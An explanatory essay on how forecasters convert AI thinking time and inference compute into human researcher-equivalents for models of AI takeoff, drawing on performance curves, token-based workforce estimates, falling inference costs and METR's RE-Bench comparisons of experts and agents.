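# Converting AI thinking time into researcher-time in forecasts of AI takeoff

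## What the forecasts need and what the curves measure

An AI takeoff is the period in which AI capabilities rise from roughly human level to far beyond it. Forecasters mostly want to know how fast it would happen. Much of that depends on AI research, because systems that can do the work of AI researchers could build better systems, which could do the work better still. To quantify this loop, a forecaster has to estimate how much human research a given amount of AI thinking replaces.

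The evidence is in different units from those the forecasts need. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, is a set of 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. Five AI models worked on each task in 12-hour runs while the group tracked the best score so far. On average, the score rises quickly, then levels off towards a ceiling it never quite reaches. Human experts' recorded effort averages 57.2 hours a task. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training organisations of AI agents, fits the same kind of curve to a single agent's scores on 49 EdgeBench tasks. That agent reaches half its ceiling in 0.30 hours, or 18 minutes.

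The data do not show that 18 minutes of AI work replaced half of 57 hours of expert work. The ceiling is the agent's own, and an expert's result may lie above or below it. Also, half the score may not represent half the work. Yet a forecast needs a figure in researcher-months, so forecasters have to derive one from the curve.

### How AI progress feeds on itself

In the simplest version of the loop, described in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), AI systems do all the research on AI software while the stock of computing hardware stays fixed. If progress then keeps accelerating from better software alone, the result is a software intelligence explosion.

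Forethought, a research organisation, illustrates this with a toy model. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the efficiency of the software, so that the same hardware can run two researchers. If each further doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, the first three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many papers, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before, and the model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months. Physical limits would stop a real system well before that.

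The loop uses computing power in several ways. *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) distinguishes the compute used to pre-train a model from inference compute, which runs the model afterwards and so powers AI thinking. Research also needs experiment compute, for trial training runs and tests. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models training, experiments and inference separately because a shortage of compute for any one could hold back progress. It cites an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 and final training runs 10%. Its authors found no data on how much inference compute AI companies use for research, but they quote a July 2026 OpenAI statement that the share of the company's research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

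A company can use inference compute to run more copies of a model, each with its own working context, to let each copy think for longer, or both. Serial speed, which is how fast one copy completes steps that must follow one another, is separate from both, and running more copies does not increase it.

### The law of motion

Most forecasts of this kind rest on one equation, which Cunningham and colleagues take from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation. In words:

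rate of progress = constant × (research input)^λ × (technology)^(1−β)

and in symbols:

Ȧ = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is the rate at which A rises, R is research input, and δ is a constant that sets the scale. For AI software, A is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. By one measure that Cunningham and colleagues give, the training time needed to match the language model GPT-2 fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, so A rose 700-fold.

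The exponent β represents how much harder ideas get to find as technology improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, δ · R^λ · A^(−β). If research input is constant and β is above zero, growth slows as A rises. If β is 1, every doubling of A halves the growth rate.

The parallel exponent, λ, captures effort lost to duplication and waiting. Two teams may test the same idea, or fifty people may wait on a result that only one of them can produce. If λ is 0.5, the pace of progress rises with the square root of the workforce, so quadrupling the number of researchers doubles the pace. Economists would call λ an elasticity, here the percentage change in pace caused by a one per cent change in the workforce. A λ below 1 also reduces the effect of errors in the conversion. A forecaster who overstates the number of AI researchers by a factor of ten overstates the immediate pace by a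 factor of about 3.2 when λ is 0.5, and by the full ten when λ is 1.

Increasing serial speed avoids this penalty. If every researcher works ten times faster and nothing else holds them up, they finish the same sequence of work in a tenth of the calendar time, with no more duplication than before. Research then moves ten times faster, whereas running ten times as many copies would make it only 3.2 times faster. However, it is a large assumption that nothing else holds the researchers up.

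If AI does all the research and each gain in efficiency lets the same hardware run proportionally more copies, R grows in proportion to A. The growth rate then varies as A^(λ−β), so progress accelerates if λ is larger than β. Forethought's toy model sets λ to 1. If the number of papers needed triples with each doubling, β is about 1.6, and progress fizzles out because β exceeds λ. If the number rises by half, β is about 0.6, and progress accelerates.

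All this treats R as a single quantity, so AI thinking time has to be counted as part of it. Cunningham and colleagues combine human researchers, AI researchers and experiment compute into one measure of research effort, so that they can use the historical record of human research to calibrate predictions of what AI research will do. They admit that it isn't obvious how to combine them, since that depends on how AI and human researchers differ and on how much extra intelligence is worth. But anyone who borrows λ and β from the human record has to express AI work in units comparable with human work, and a count of tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) is not comparable.

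### What a performance curve records

A performance curve plots accuracy or score against the tokens, time or money spent on a task. The formula that *EdgeBench* and *Avalon-M1* both fit can be written as

S(t) = C / (1 + (h/t)^k)

where S is the score after time t, C is the ceiling, h is the time taken to reach half of the ceiling, and k sets how abruptly the score rises. When k is below 1, late gains come slowly. Take h as 0.3 hours and, purely for illustration, k as 0.5. The agent is at 50% of its ceiling after 18 minutes, 76% after 3 hours, 91% after 30 hours and 97% after 300. Each of those steps multiplies the time by ten and buys less than the one before.

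Charts of such results usually have a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which equal distances stand for equal multiples of cost. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) warns that people easily misread them. A straight line means that every further point of accuracy multiplies the cost by the same factor, even though it looks like steady progress. When OpenAI first showed results for its o3 model on the ARC-AGI puzzles, the high-compute version cost about $3,000 for a task that an untrained person would do for $3. The essay also distinguishes moving the whole curve to the left, which makes the same results cheaper by a constant factor, from raising the ceiling, which allows results that were previously impossible at any budget. Raising the ceiling matters far more to a forecast of research.

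The point where the curve bends depends heavily on the task. In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), accuracy on two sets of routine mathematics problems is already flat at 256 thinking tokens, the smallest budget tested, while accuracy on the harder AIME competition problems never settles. Accuracy can also fall with more thinking. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) documents models that abandon correct answers after extended reasoning. A forecaster therefore can't look up a single curve for a model and apply it to research in general.

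The ceiling is somewhat uncertain because it is estimated by fitting a formula to the scores, not observed directly. On EdgeBench, the formula above misses the observed averages by 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 0.717 for a straight line in log time, which is reasonable evidence that the curve flattens. But three other S-shaped formulas fit almost as well, missing by 0.398 to 0.404 points, and curves that agree over 12 or 72 hours can diverge over a month. The curve is smooth because it averages many tasks. Individual EdgeBench tasks show long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and occasional regressions, and a research project probably looks more like a single task than like the average of all 134.

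The vertical axis of these curves doesn't measure human labour. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of packing 26 circles into a square, where the score is the sum of the radii. Raising the score from 2.634 to 2.635 set a record, although going from 1 to 2 is trivial. The paper therefore drops raw scores and rates an agent's best solution at each token budget by how often it beats the best solutions from other budgets, much as chess ratings come from wins and losses. These ratings make different tasks comparable, but converting them into human labour requires results from people on the same task. The paper makes that comparison using past entries to a programming contest. Over several days the agents' curves flattened, while the ten best human contestants kept improving and overtook them. On the observed trend, more AI time at the end of that comparison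 doesn't correspond to any length of human work, because the agents had stopped gaining much from it.

### Running time, task length and calendar time

Discussions of AI research tend to mix up three kinds of time: the hours the AI runs, the hours a human would need for the same task, and the calendar time until the progress arrives. In EdgeBench, the 12 hours of a run are AI time and the 57.2 hours are expert time. Neither figure is a forecast of when progress will arrive.

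The most widely quoted measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is expressed in human time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long human experts take, at which an AI agent succeeds with a given probability. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. These figures refer to the time human experts would need, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task, because a thousand people could share them out. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix exposes a problem that makes sense only in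 light of the earlier attempts.

An agent's running time can be mistaken for human time as easily. After OpenAI announced that its systems did 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that the figure measures how much work the company hands to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent that spends a day on something a person would finish in an hour still adds a day to the count.

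Converting either of these to calendar time takes more information. A METR researcher writes in METR (2026) that converting the time horizon into research speed-up would require knowing how long people spend prompting the AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves. He adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures may take more human labour to fix. OpenAI expects the least automatable tasks to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, with compute as a further limit.

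### Where a curve can enter a forecast

In the law of motion, a performance curve can change how many copies the compute supports, how good each decision is, and how long each decision takes.

The number of copies depends on the budget at which the AI matches a human researcher, which can be read off the curve. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a frontier model could run probably hundreds of thousands of copies of it. But if an AI must think for thousands of seconds to match one second of expert thought, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand experts. With λ at 0.5, a thousandfold cut in effective workers slows progress about 32-fold. Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that rapid growth in the compute spent on running models would reduce the impact of the first human-level models.

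Reading the curve upwards gives the quality of each decision. With more thought, an AI might choose a more informative experiment or spot a bug before the training run starts. Forecasters usually model this skill as research taste, and it matters most when experiment compute is scarce. The curve's ceiling also limits this skill. If an AI levels off below a good human researcher at choosing experiments, it will not catch up by thinking longer, and adding copies of it only adds more choices of the same quality.

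The delay from AI thinking depends on serial speed. At an assumed 100 tokens a second, a decision that takes a million tokens of consecutive reasoning takes 2.8 hours. Forty such decisions, each waiting on the one before, take nearly five days. At ten million tokens each, they take more than six weeks, no matter how many other copies are running. Faster thinking also does not shorten the experiments between decisions. If a ten-week project involves four weeks of thinking and six of waiting for results, thinking ten times faster shortens it to 6.4 weeks. Forethought counts experiments and months-long training runs among the main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, though it expects better algorithms to make both cheaper and faster.

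More thinking per decision moves the AI to the right along its curve, which may improve the decision, but it also lengthens the delay and leaves less compute for other copies. A forecast counts the same compute twice if it combines the decision quality from the far end of the curve with the number of copies that could run at the near end.

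## How many researchers a stock of compute can run

The quickest way to express AI thinking as human labour is to count tokens. A forecaster estimates how many tokens a company's chips can produce in a day and how many a human worker gets through in a day, then divides the first by the second. This gives a number of workers, which the forecaster can enter into the law of motion as research input. *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (Denain, Ho and Sevilla, 2025) does this calculation for OpenAI. It was written for Epoch AI, a research organisation that measures trends in AI.

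### Dividing tokens by workers

One estimate of OpenAI's daily token output combines a calculation from its hardware with another from its usage. Epoch AI put the company's computing power at the equivalent of about 1.1 million Nvidia H100 AI chips, with about 480,000 of them running models for users. If those chips achieve 5% to 30% of their peak speed, they can do about 10^25 arithmetic operations a day. GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, probably needs 100 to 600 billion operations per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. ChatGPT was probably sending 4 billion messages a day, which at 4,000 tokens each makes 16 trillion tokens. Customers who connect their own software to the model might add a quarter, bringing the usage estimate to 20 trillion. Combining the two estimates gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

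Deciding how many tokens make up a day of human work is harder. If human thought runs at about 380 words a minute, an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and OpenAI could run 80 million AI workers. This assumes that one GPT-5 token is equal to one token of human thought. An alternative is to count the tokens GPT-5 uses on software tasks that METR has timed people doing. It typically uses 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. An eight-hour day then comes to 800,000 to 8 million tokens, which reduces the workforce to between 2.4 and 24 million.

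Denain and his co-authors combined these figures into a median of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, though their subtitle gives the figure as "tens of millions". The top of the interval is 750 times the bottom, which still leaves a 27-fold uncertainty in the pace of research with λ at 0.5. Most of the spread comes from the number of tokens per day counted as one human worker's output, for which estimates range from 240,000 to 8 million.

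Some earlier estimates divided a stock of compute by the computing power of a human brain instead of counting tokens. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, OpenAI's chips are equivalent to about 100,000 workers. The paper describes this as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but it is about 70 times smaller than that estimate's median of 7 million.

They add that OpenAI could not do the jobs of 7 million people, because GPT-5 cannot do many tasks however long it runs. Their estimate also ignores how fast the AI works, and it includes all the compute OpenAI was using to serve its customers, most of which a real company would keep using for that. Still, the leading AI companies had only about 10,000 employees between them, and not all were researchers. If AI could do those employees' work, even one per cent of 7 million would outnumber them seven to one.

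### Counting sessions instead of workers

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the whole world could run at once. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits the production of AI chips, so they used projected memory shipments for 2025 to 2027 to calculate how many chips manufacturers could make, measured in Nvidia GB300 equivalents. They then multiplied that number by the number of agents each chip can run at once. An agent here is one session of a model, running continuously.

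Epoch AI estimates that this stock of compute could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using frontier models. Agents can work all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so Li and Bye equate this to the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, matching the hours of 8 billion workers.

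The 2025 estimate of 7 million workers and the 2026 estimate of several hundred million measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't show growth. The 2025 estimate covers one company's chips at one moment, while the 2026 estimate covers three years of the world's memory production. The 2025 figure also depends on an estimate of how many tokens a human-sized piece of work takes. The 2026 calculation has no such step, so it counts an hour of running as an hour of work, whatever the agent gets done. Li and Bye note that they compare only hours, that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of the work varies.

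A forecast of AI research needs to count only the share of these agents that one company would use for research. For example, if a company had a tenth of the chips and used a tenth of those for its AI researchers, it could run 330,000 to 1.7 million sessions. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a detailed takeoff scenario, gives a similar number, with a leading company running about a million copies on 6% of its compute at the end of 2027. But each of those copies thinks 50 times faster than a human, which makes them a far larger workforce than a million sessions of unstated speed.

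The number of sessions per chip is uncertain too. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, compares the 4.6-fold growth in capacity with a rise of only 2.6 times in raw computing power. The two differ because an agent works with a long context that the chip must hold in memory and read repeatedly, so the size and speed of the memory matter as well as the arithmetic. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), on the Russian technology site iXBT, Epoch's model gives a GB300 eight times the agent capacity of an H200 from the previous generation. When Epoch checked the model against an actual AI system, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Errors of this size matter less than errors in the human side of the division, but the two multiply together.

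### Why a copy is not a fixed amount of compute

Both estimates are of how many copies of a model the chips can run without changing the model. But developers can also improve a model's answers by letting it think for longer, and then each copy needs more compute. When a company finishes training a model, it can use the training chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has estimated that they could run millions of copies. Ord calculates that if the model needs 100 times as much inference compute to reach the required standard, the company can immediately put it to work on only 1% as many tasks. By the same reasoning, Epoch's 7 million digital workers would become 70,000.

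Ord suggests in a footnote that we could think of the copies as 100 times slower rather than 100 times fewer, since the chips do the same number of human-days of work each day either way. But the two have different effects on research, and which one happens depends on how the company spends the extra compute. It might run 100 attempts at once and keep the best. Each AI researcher then occupies 100 sessions, so there are 100 times fewer researchers, working at their old speed. Or it might have each copy reason for 100 times longer, which leaves about as many copies as before, each 100 times slower. If λ is 0.5 and thinking is the only thing holding research up, having fewer copies slows research tenfold, while having slower copies slows it a hundredfold.

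AI systems start with some speed advantage over people. At 380 words a minute, a person thinks at about 8 tokens a second. A model that produces 100 tokens a second thinks 12 times faster than a person if it needs no more tokens than they do, but about 8 times slower if it needs 100 times as many.

Ord also expects the first human-level systems to be expensive. By Epoch's 2025 figures, an hour's debugging by GPT-5 cost $1 to $10, while a software engineer would charge $50 to $100. With 100 times more thinking, the AI would cost $100 to $1,000. At that price, few customers would replace people with it, so the AI company would not earn the profits to pay for more chips and more copies. Ord thinks human-level AI may for a time cost more than human labour. A company might still pay the higher price for research if it were short of researchers or in a hurry, but it would have to take the compute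 from something else.

Developers accept these costs because thinking can stand in for training. In an earlier version of the essay, which Forethought published, Ord gives a rule of thumb:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Using 100 times more inference, or two orders of magnitude (factors of ten), counts as using 1.4 orders of magnitude more pre-training, which is about 25 times more. The rule summarises studies in which ten times as much inference improved results as much as 3 to 10 times as much pre-training. So a company that can't afford a training run 25 times larger can get a similar improvement by having its model think 100 times longer, but it has to pay for the extra inference on every task.

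Ord acknowledges that the rule has limits. Gains from longer thinking often level off after a few orders of magnitude, and researchers have needed substantial time to develop methods that get past that point. Longer thinking also helps most on tasks that have checkable answers, such as some mathematics and programming, or that call for methodical reasoning. Some research work is like this, such as finding a bug, but some is much less checkable, such as deciding which of five ideas deserves a month of experiments. The 0.7 is probably too generous for the less checkable work.

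### Why large training runs imply many copies

An argument from before long-reasoning models became common suggests that copies of a model will be plentiful. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token of training text, while running it takes about two per parameter for each token it produces. The chips used for training could therefore run the model for the same length of time and produce about three times as many tokens as it was trained on.

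If a model with a trillion parameters is trained for 100 days on 20 trillion tokens, the same chips could produce 60 trillion tokens in the next 100 days, or about 7 million a second. If human thought runs at 8 tokens a second, that is equivalent to more than 800,000 people thinking around the clock. The true number would be lower, because chips usually do less arithmetic per second when they run a model than when they train one.

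The more compute it takes to train a human-level AI, the more copies of it the company that trains it will have enough chips to run. Developers commonly use about 20 training tokens per parameter, so 100 times as much training compute goes into a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text. Each token then takes ten times as much compute to produce, but the company has 100 times as many chips, so it can produce ten times as many tokens as before.

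Tokens will therefore be abundant well before each one is worth much. If each token were worth a second of an expert's thinking, the chips would already be doing far more research than all human researchers. So when AI first does more research than people, the average token must be worth much less than that. The research would come from a lot of mediocre thinking, with AI systems reasoning at length, splitting jobs into small pieces, and generating many possible solutions for every one they kept.

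Long reasoning is a way of adding up mediocre thoughts. A model that improves sharply with longer reasoning may look from the outside like a single very clever AI, but a person could have taken each of its steps. As far as tokens are concerned, this is a good reply to the objection that one slow, brilliant system is not the same as many mediocre ones, but it means conceding Ord's point about copies. The same number of tokens could support a million AI researchers or ten thousand, depending on how many mediocre thoughts it takes to make one good one.

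The argument also assumes that running more copies of a model can at least partly make up for its lower ability. If it can't, people will keep doing nearly all the research until a model is good enough to do it, and then many copies of that model will take over quite suddenly.

The number of AI researchers a company can run also depends on whether its training chips are available for that use. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* disputes the assumption that a company will train a digital researcher on a cluster and then run millions of instances on the same cluster. It predicts that cloud providers will use most of their new chips to serve customers. The AI researchers would also need some of the chips for experiments to test their ideas, which would leave fewer for running researchers.

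### How long a shortage of copies would last

If the first AI researchers are expensive to run, their number will grow as the cost of running AI at their level of ability falls. That cost has been falling very fast, but published estimates of the rate differ widely, partly because they track the prices of different things.

The steepest reported declines are in the price per token. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* cites Stanford's AI Index, in which a million tokens from a model at GPT-3.5's level cost $20 in November 2022 and 7 cents in October 2024. Across six benchmarks, Epoch AI found that the price per token for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. For GPT-4's level on a set of PhD-level science questions, the factor was 40 per year.

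But the number of copies depends on the cost of each piece of work, and a model with cheaper tokens may need many more of them to reach the same score. If the price of a token falls 40-fold but the model uses ten times as many, the cost of an answer falls only fourfold. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures the cost of running a whole benchmark. It finds that the cost of reaching a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and attributes about a factor of 3 to better algorithms.

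Emberson and Roodman's *The plunging price of thought* (2026), a report for Epoch AI, also counts the tokens used but still finds a faster fall in price, of 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* gives an example from the report. OpenAI's o3 model reached a certain score on hard science questions for 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for 0.04 cents a question.

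The table shows how long each rate would take to make up for a model that needs 100 times too much compute.

| Estimate | What gets cheaper | Fall per year | Time to fall 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, six benchmarks | A token at a given level of performance | 9 to 900 times | 8 months to 2.1 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | 5 to 10 times | 2 to 2.9 years |
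| Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms only | A benchmark run at a given score | About 3 times | 4.2 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | A benchmark question at a given score | About 13 times | 1.8 years |

The first AI researchers would depend on frontier capabilities, whose prices fall fastest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports from Emberson and Roodman's study that the cost of a capability falls by about 66% a quarter when it is new and by 32% a quarter two years later. At the faster rate, a 100-fold shortage would last little more than a year. However, the study suggests that companies may charge extra for a new capability until competitors catch up. To the extent that the early fall comes from shrinking profit margins, it would not let an AI company run more copies of its own model.

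A software intelligence explosion holds hardware fixed by definition, so only the row for better algorithms applies. If algorithms improved at the historical rate of about threefold a year, a 100-fold shortage would last just over four years. The explosion would shorten this by speeding up algorithmic progress, but it would have to begin with few AI researchers.

If the supply of chips keeps growing, the wait is shorter. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock of AI compute has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Better algorithms raise the combined growth to about tenfold a year, so a company whose stock grew as fast as the world's would make up the shortage in two years.

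There is also some evidence that the shortage might not be so severe to begin with. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, recalculated the growth of AI time horizons under limits on how much the AI could cost relative to a person doing the same task. Even under the strictest limit, the horizon doubled about every three months. If recent progress had come mainly from spending more on each task, the strict limits should have slowed it. But Redwood acknowledges that AI systems may succeed mostly on the cheaper tasks of any given length, which would make a typical task look cheaper than it is.

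### What a token is worth

In all these counts, every token has the same value, but the number of tokens that replaces an hour of human work varies enormously with the work. Denain and his co-authors mention that GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than a human translator's thinking would amount to, but needs more tokens than a person on METR's tasks.

The hard parts of a job account for most of the tokens an AI needs to do it. Suppose an AI needs 100,000 tokens to replace an hour of the easier half of a researcher's day, and 10 million for an hour of the harder half. It then needs about 40 million tokens a day, 99% of them for the harder half. OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would support about 470,000 such researchers. Measuring only the easier half would give an estimate of 24 million researchers.

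Epoch's method also converts an hour of work to a day by multiplying by eight, which treats a day's work as eight separate one-hour tasks. Research is usually closer to one long task, and an AI that loses track of its earlier work may need far more than eight times the tokens, or may not finish. METR's tasks are also mostly software tasks with a clear measure of success, the kind where extra thinking helps most.

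It would be better to divide by the number of tokens an AI needs to match a particular expert on the same piece of research, but for some work no number of tokens may be enough. In November 2026 Epoch AI tried six models, including the top two on its index of AI capabilities, on tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee. More chips would run more sessions of those models, but until one of them meets that standard with some number of tokens, the compute can't be converted into a number of researchers this way.

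## Reading researcher-time off a performance curve

When people and an AI have attempted the same task, a forecaster can compare them without counting tokens. The forecaster finds the score the AI reaches with a given budget, then finds how long a specified type of human expert takes to reach the same score. That time is the AI's human-equivalent time on the task. If an agent scores 0.6 overnight and experienced engineers usually need five hours to score 0.6, the overnight run replaced five hours of an engineer's work.

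This equal-performance conversion works even if half the raw score doesn't represent half the work, because it only matches equal scores. But it needs a human curve as well as an AI curve, and a forecast about months of research usually needs parts of both curves that nobody has measured.

### Two logarithmic curves

The simplest case is one in which both curves are straight lines on a logarithmic time axis, so that each doubling of time adds a fixed number of points:

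H(t) = a_H + g_H · log₂(t/t₀)

A(t) = a_A + g_A · log₂(t/t₀)

H and A are the human's and the AI's scores after t hours, a_H and a_A are their scores at some reference time t₀, and g_H and g_A are the points each gains per doubling. Setting the AI's score after T_A hours equal to the human's score after T_H hours, and solving for T_H, gives

T_H = t₀ · 2^((a_A − a_H)/g_H) · (T_A/t₀)^(g_A/g_H)

If the curves cross at a time T*, this simplifies to

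T_H/T* = (T_A/T*)^(g_A/g_H)

Human-equivalent time therefore grows as AI time raised to a power equal to the AI's performance gain per doubling of time divided by the human's. If the AI gains half as much per doubling as the human, quadrupling its time only doubles the human-equivalent time.

In an illustrative example, the human scores 0.2 and the AI 0.5 after 2 hours, and each doubling of time adds 0.25 to the human's score and 0.1 to the AI's. The AI's lead of 0.3 shrinks by 0.15 with each doubling, so the curves cross at 8 hours, when both score 0.7. Human-equivalent time grows as the AI's time raised to the power 0.1 ÷ 0.25, or 0.4. At 128 hours the AI has run for 16 times the crossing time, so its human-equivalent time is 8 × 16^0.4, or about 24 hours. A human working month of 160 hours is 20 times the crossing time. The AI needs 8 × 20^(1/0.4) hours to match it, which is about 14,300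 hours, or 20 months of running without a break.

| AI hours | Score | Human hours for the same score | Human hours replaced per AI hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 0.70 | 8 | 1 |
| 32 | 0.90 | 14 | 0.44 |
| 128 | 1.10 | 24 | 0.19 |
| 14,300 | 1.78 | 160 | 0.011 |

(Scores above 1 make sense on a scale where 1 marks a good reference solution that someone could still improve on. They would make no sense as percentages of questions answered correctly.)

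The exchange rate between this AI's hours and human hours depends on the length of the task. A forecaster who measured it on two-hour tasks would find that each AI hour replaced 2.3 human hours, and would conclude that the AI could do a month's work in about 70 hours. It would actually need about 200 times as long. The answer is also very sensitive to the slope. If the AI gained 0.12 points per doubling instead of 0.1, it would need about 3,300 hours to match the month. If it gained 0.08, it would need about 132,000. Those slopes would be hard to tell apart on a benchmark with only a few tasks.

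Logarithmic curves also rise forever, while the curves that fit the EdgeBench data level off at a ceiling. Rearranging their formula, with its ceiling C, half-way time h and steepness k, gives the time at which the AI reaches a score s:

t = h · (s/(C − s))^(1/k)

As s approaches C, the time grows without limit. If the human's score is at or above C, no finite amount of thinking is enough.

Two AIs can score the same at short budgets but have different ceilings. An AI with a ceiling of 0.808, an h of 1.23 hours and a k of 1 would also score 0.5 at 2 hours and 0.7 at 8 hours, like the AI in the table. But the human reaches 0.808 in just under 11 hours, so this second AI could never replace even 11 hours of the human's work. A measurement at 32 hours would distinguish the two, since the first AI would score 0.90 by then and the second 0.78.

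The conversion can also fail in the other direction, when people's scores level off below the AI's. A forecaster could then say that those people would not have matched the AI's score however long they worked, but could not give a figure in months.

### Slopes on a logarithmic chart

On a chart with a logarithmic time axis, the exponent in the conversion is the ratio of the two lines' slopes. In an essay on such charts for Forethought, Ord highlights one in which METR plotted the performance of people and several AI models on machine-learning research tasks. The human line is steeper than any of the models' lines. Ord considers a steeper slope or a higher ceiling a much bigger advance than a shift to the left.

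Ord's point holds for the illustrative AI. Making it ten times faster moves its curve to the left and cuts the time it needs to match a human month from 14,300 hours to 1,430. Doubling its slope instead, while keeping its score at 2 hours the same, cuts that time to about 170 hours. Ord's example of a change in slope is alpha-beta pruning, a method that lets game-playing programs skip lines of play that can't affect the result. It halves the exponent in the computation needed to search ahead, which doubles the slope.

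A steady slope doesn't show how the AI makes its gains. Ord compares OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, with the results in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran models up to thousands of times on each problem and kept the best answer. Those results also look fairly straight between about 20% and 80% when plotted on a logarithmic axis. He guesses that o1 did better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI's published curves don't show by how much. The difference matters for research because taking the best of a thousand answers only works if someone can recognise the best one without much effort.

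He also points out that the ARC-AGI results for o1 and o3 never covered the same costs, so nobody could compare the two models at equal cost. A human curve and an AI curve also need to overlap before they can be compared. The underlying curves are usually S-shaped, so they are steepest in the middle. A ratio of slopes measured there won't hold near the top, where a forecast of months of research has to use it.

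### People and agents on RE-Bench

The chart Ord picked out comes from METR's RE-Bench (2024), which is still one of the few published comparisons of people and AI agents on the same AI research tasks over a range of time budgets. It has seven environments, each with a task, a working starting solution and a score that can keep improving. The starting solution scores 0 and a strong reference solution scores 1. METR collected 71 eight-hour attempts by human experts.

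METR's Neev Parikh explained the tasks and the scoring in The Cognitive Revolution's *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, an interview from December 2024. In one task, participants run small experiments to predict the best settings for a larger model they aren't allowed to train. In another, they repair a language model whose internal table of words is scrambled. In a third, they build a language model without using division or exponentiation, which rules out most of the standard methods. The experts could use the internet and AI chatbots.

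METR counted an agent's budget as its total running time across all its attempts at a task. An eight-hour budget could mean sixteen half-hour runs or four two-hour runs. Each run started from scratch, and only the best result counted. To get an average score for a budget, METR repeatedly drew the number of runs that fit the budget at random and averaged the best scores from each draw.

With two hours, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were narrowly ahead, so the curves crossed somewhere between two and eight hours. With 32 hours, the experts scored twice as high as the best agent. In the interview, the host judged from the chart that agents with 64 hours scored almost as high as people with eight, and Parikh agreed that people were still somewhat better. If so, 64 hours of agent time replaced a little less than one expert's working day.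 The agents also had eight times as many hours on the GPUs, the chips that run the experiments.

The crossing point depends partly on how METR measured people. Experts got little done in the first couple of hours because they were still learning about the problem. They also had eight hours to finish, and would probably have worked differently with a two-hour deadline. A researcher on a long project only has to learn the problem once, so the agents' fourfold lead at two hours would overstate what they could contribute to a month of research.

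Beyond eight hours, the human curve does not show the progress of a single researcher. For the score at 32 hours, METR took the best result from four different people who had each worked for eight hours. One person with 32 hours could have built on the results of the first eight hours, and might have done better.

The crossing point from 2024 is no guide to current models, because newer models have done much better on these tasks. Stanford AIMS Lab's *RE-Bench* page compiles pass rates from the logs of METR's time-horizon tests. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, passed 97% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 62%, GPT-5 38%, and o1-preview, one of the models in the original study, about 1%.

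However, these pass rates don't provide a new crossing point. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) used RE-Bench among other tasks when they introduced METR's time horizon, which depends only on whether an agent passes or fails. An agent that barely passes gets the same credit as one that far exceeds the pass mark. Once a model passes nearly every time, the test can't measure how many more hours of human work the model could replace.

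Newer AI curves have no human curves to compare them with. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave six models 26 engineering tasks, with time limits ranging from 1/128 of the full allowance to all of it. The full allowance was 4 to 18 hours. OpenAI's two models gained about 5 points on a 100-point scale each time the limit doubled, consistent with a logarithmic curve. Anthropic's two gained about 2 points per doubling at the shortest limits and about 10 at the longest, so their curves were still getting steeper. In 2024, the agents' flattening curves would have led a forecaster to expect the opposite.

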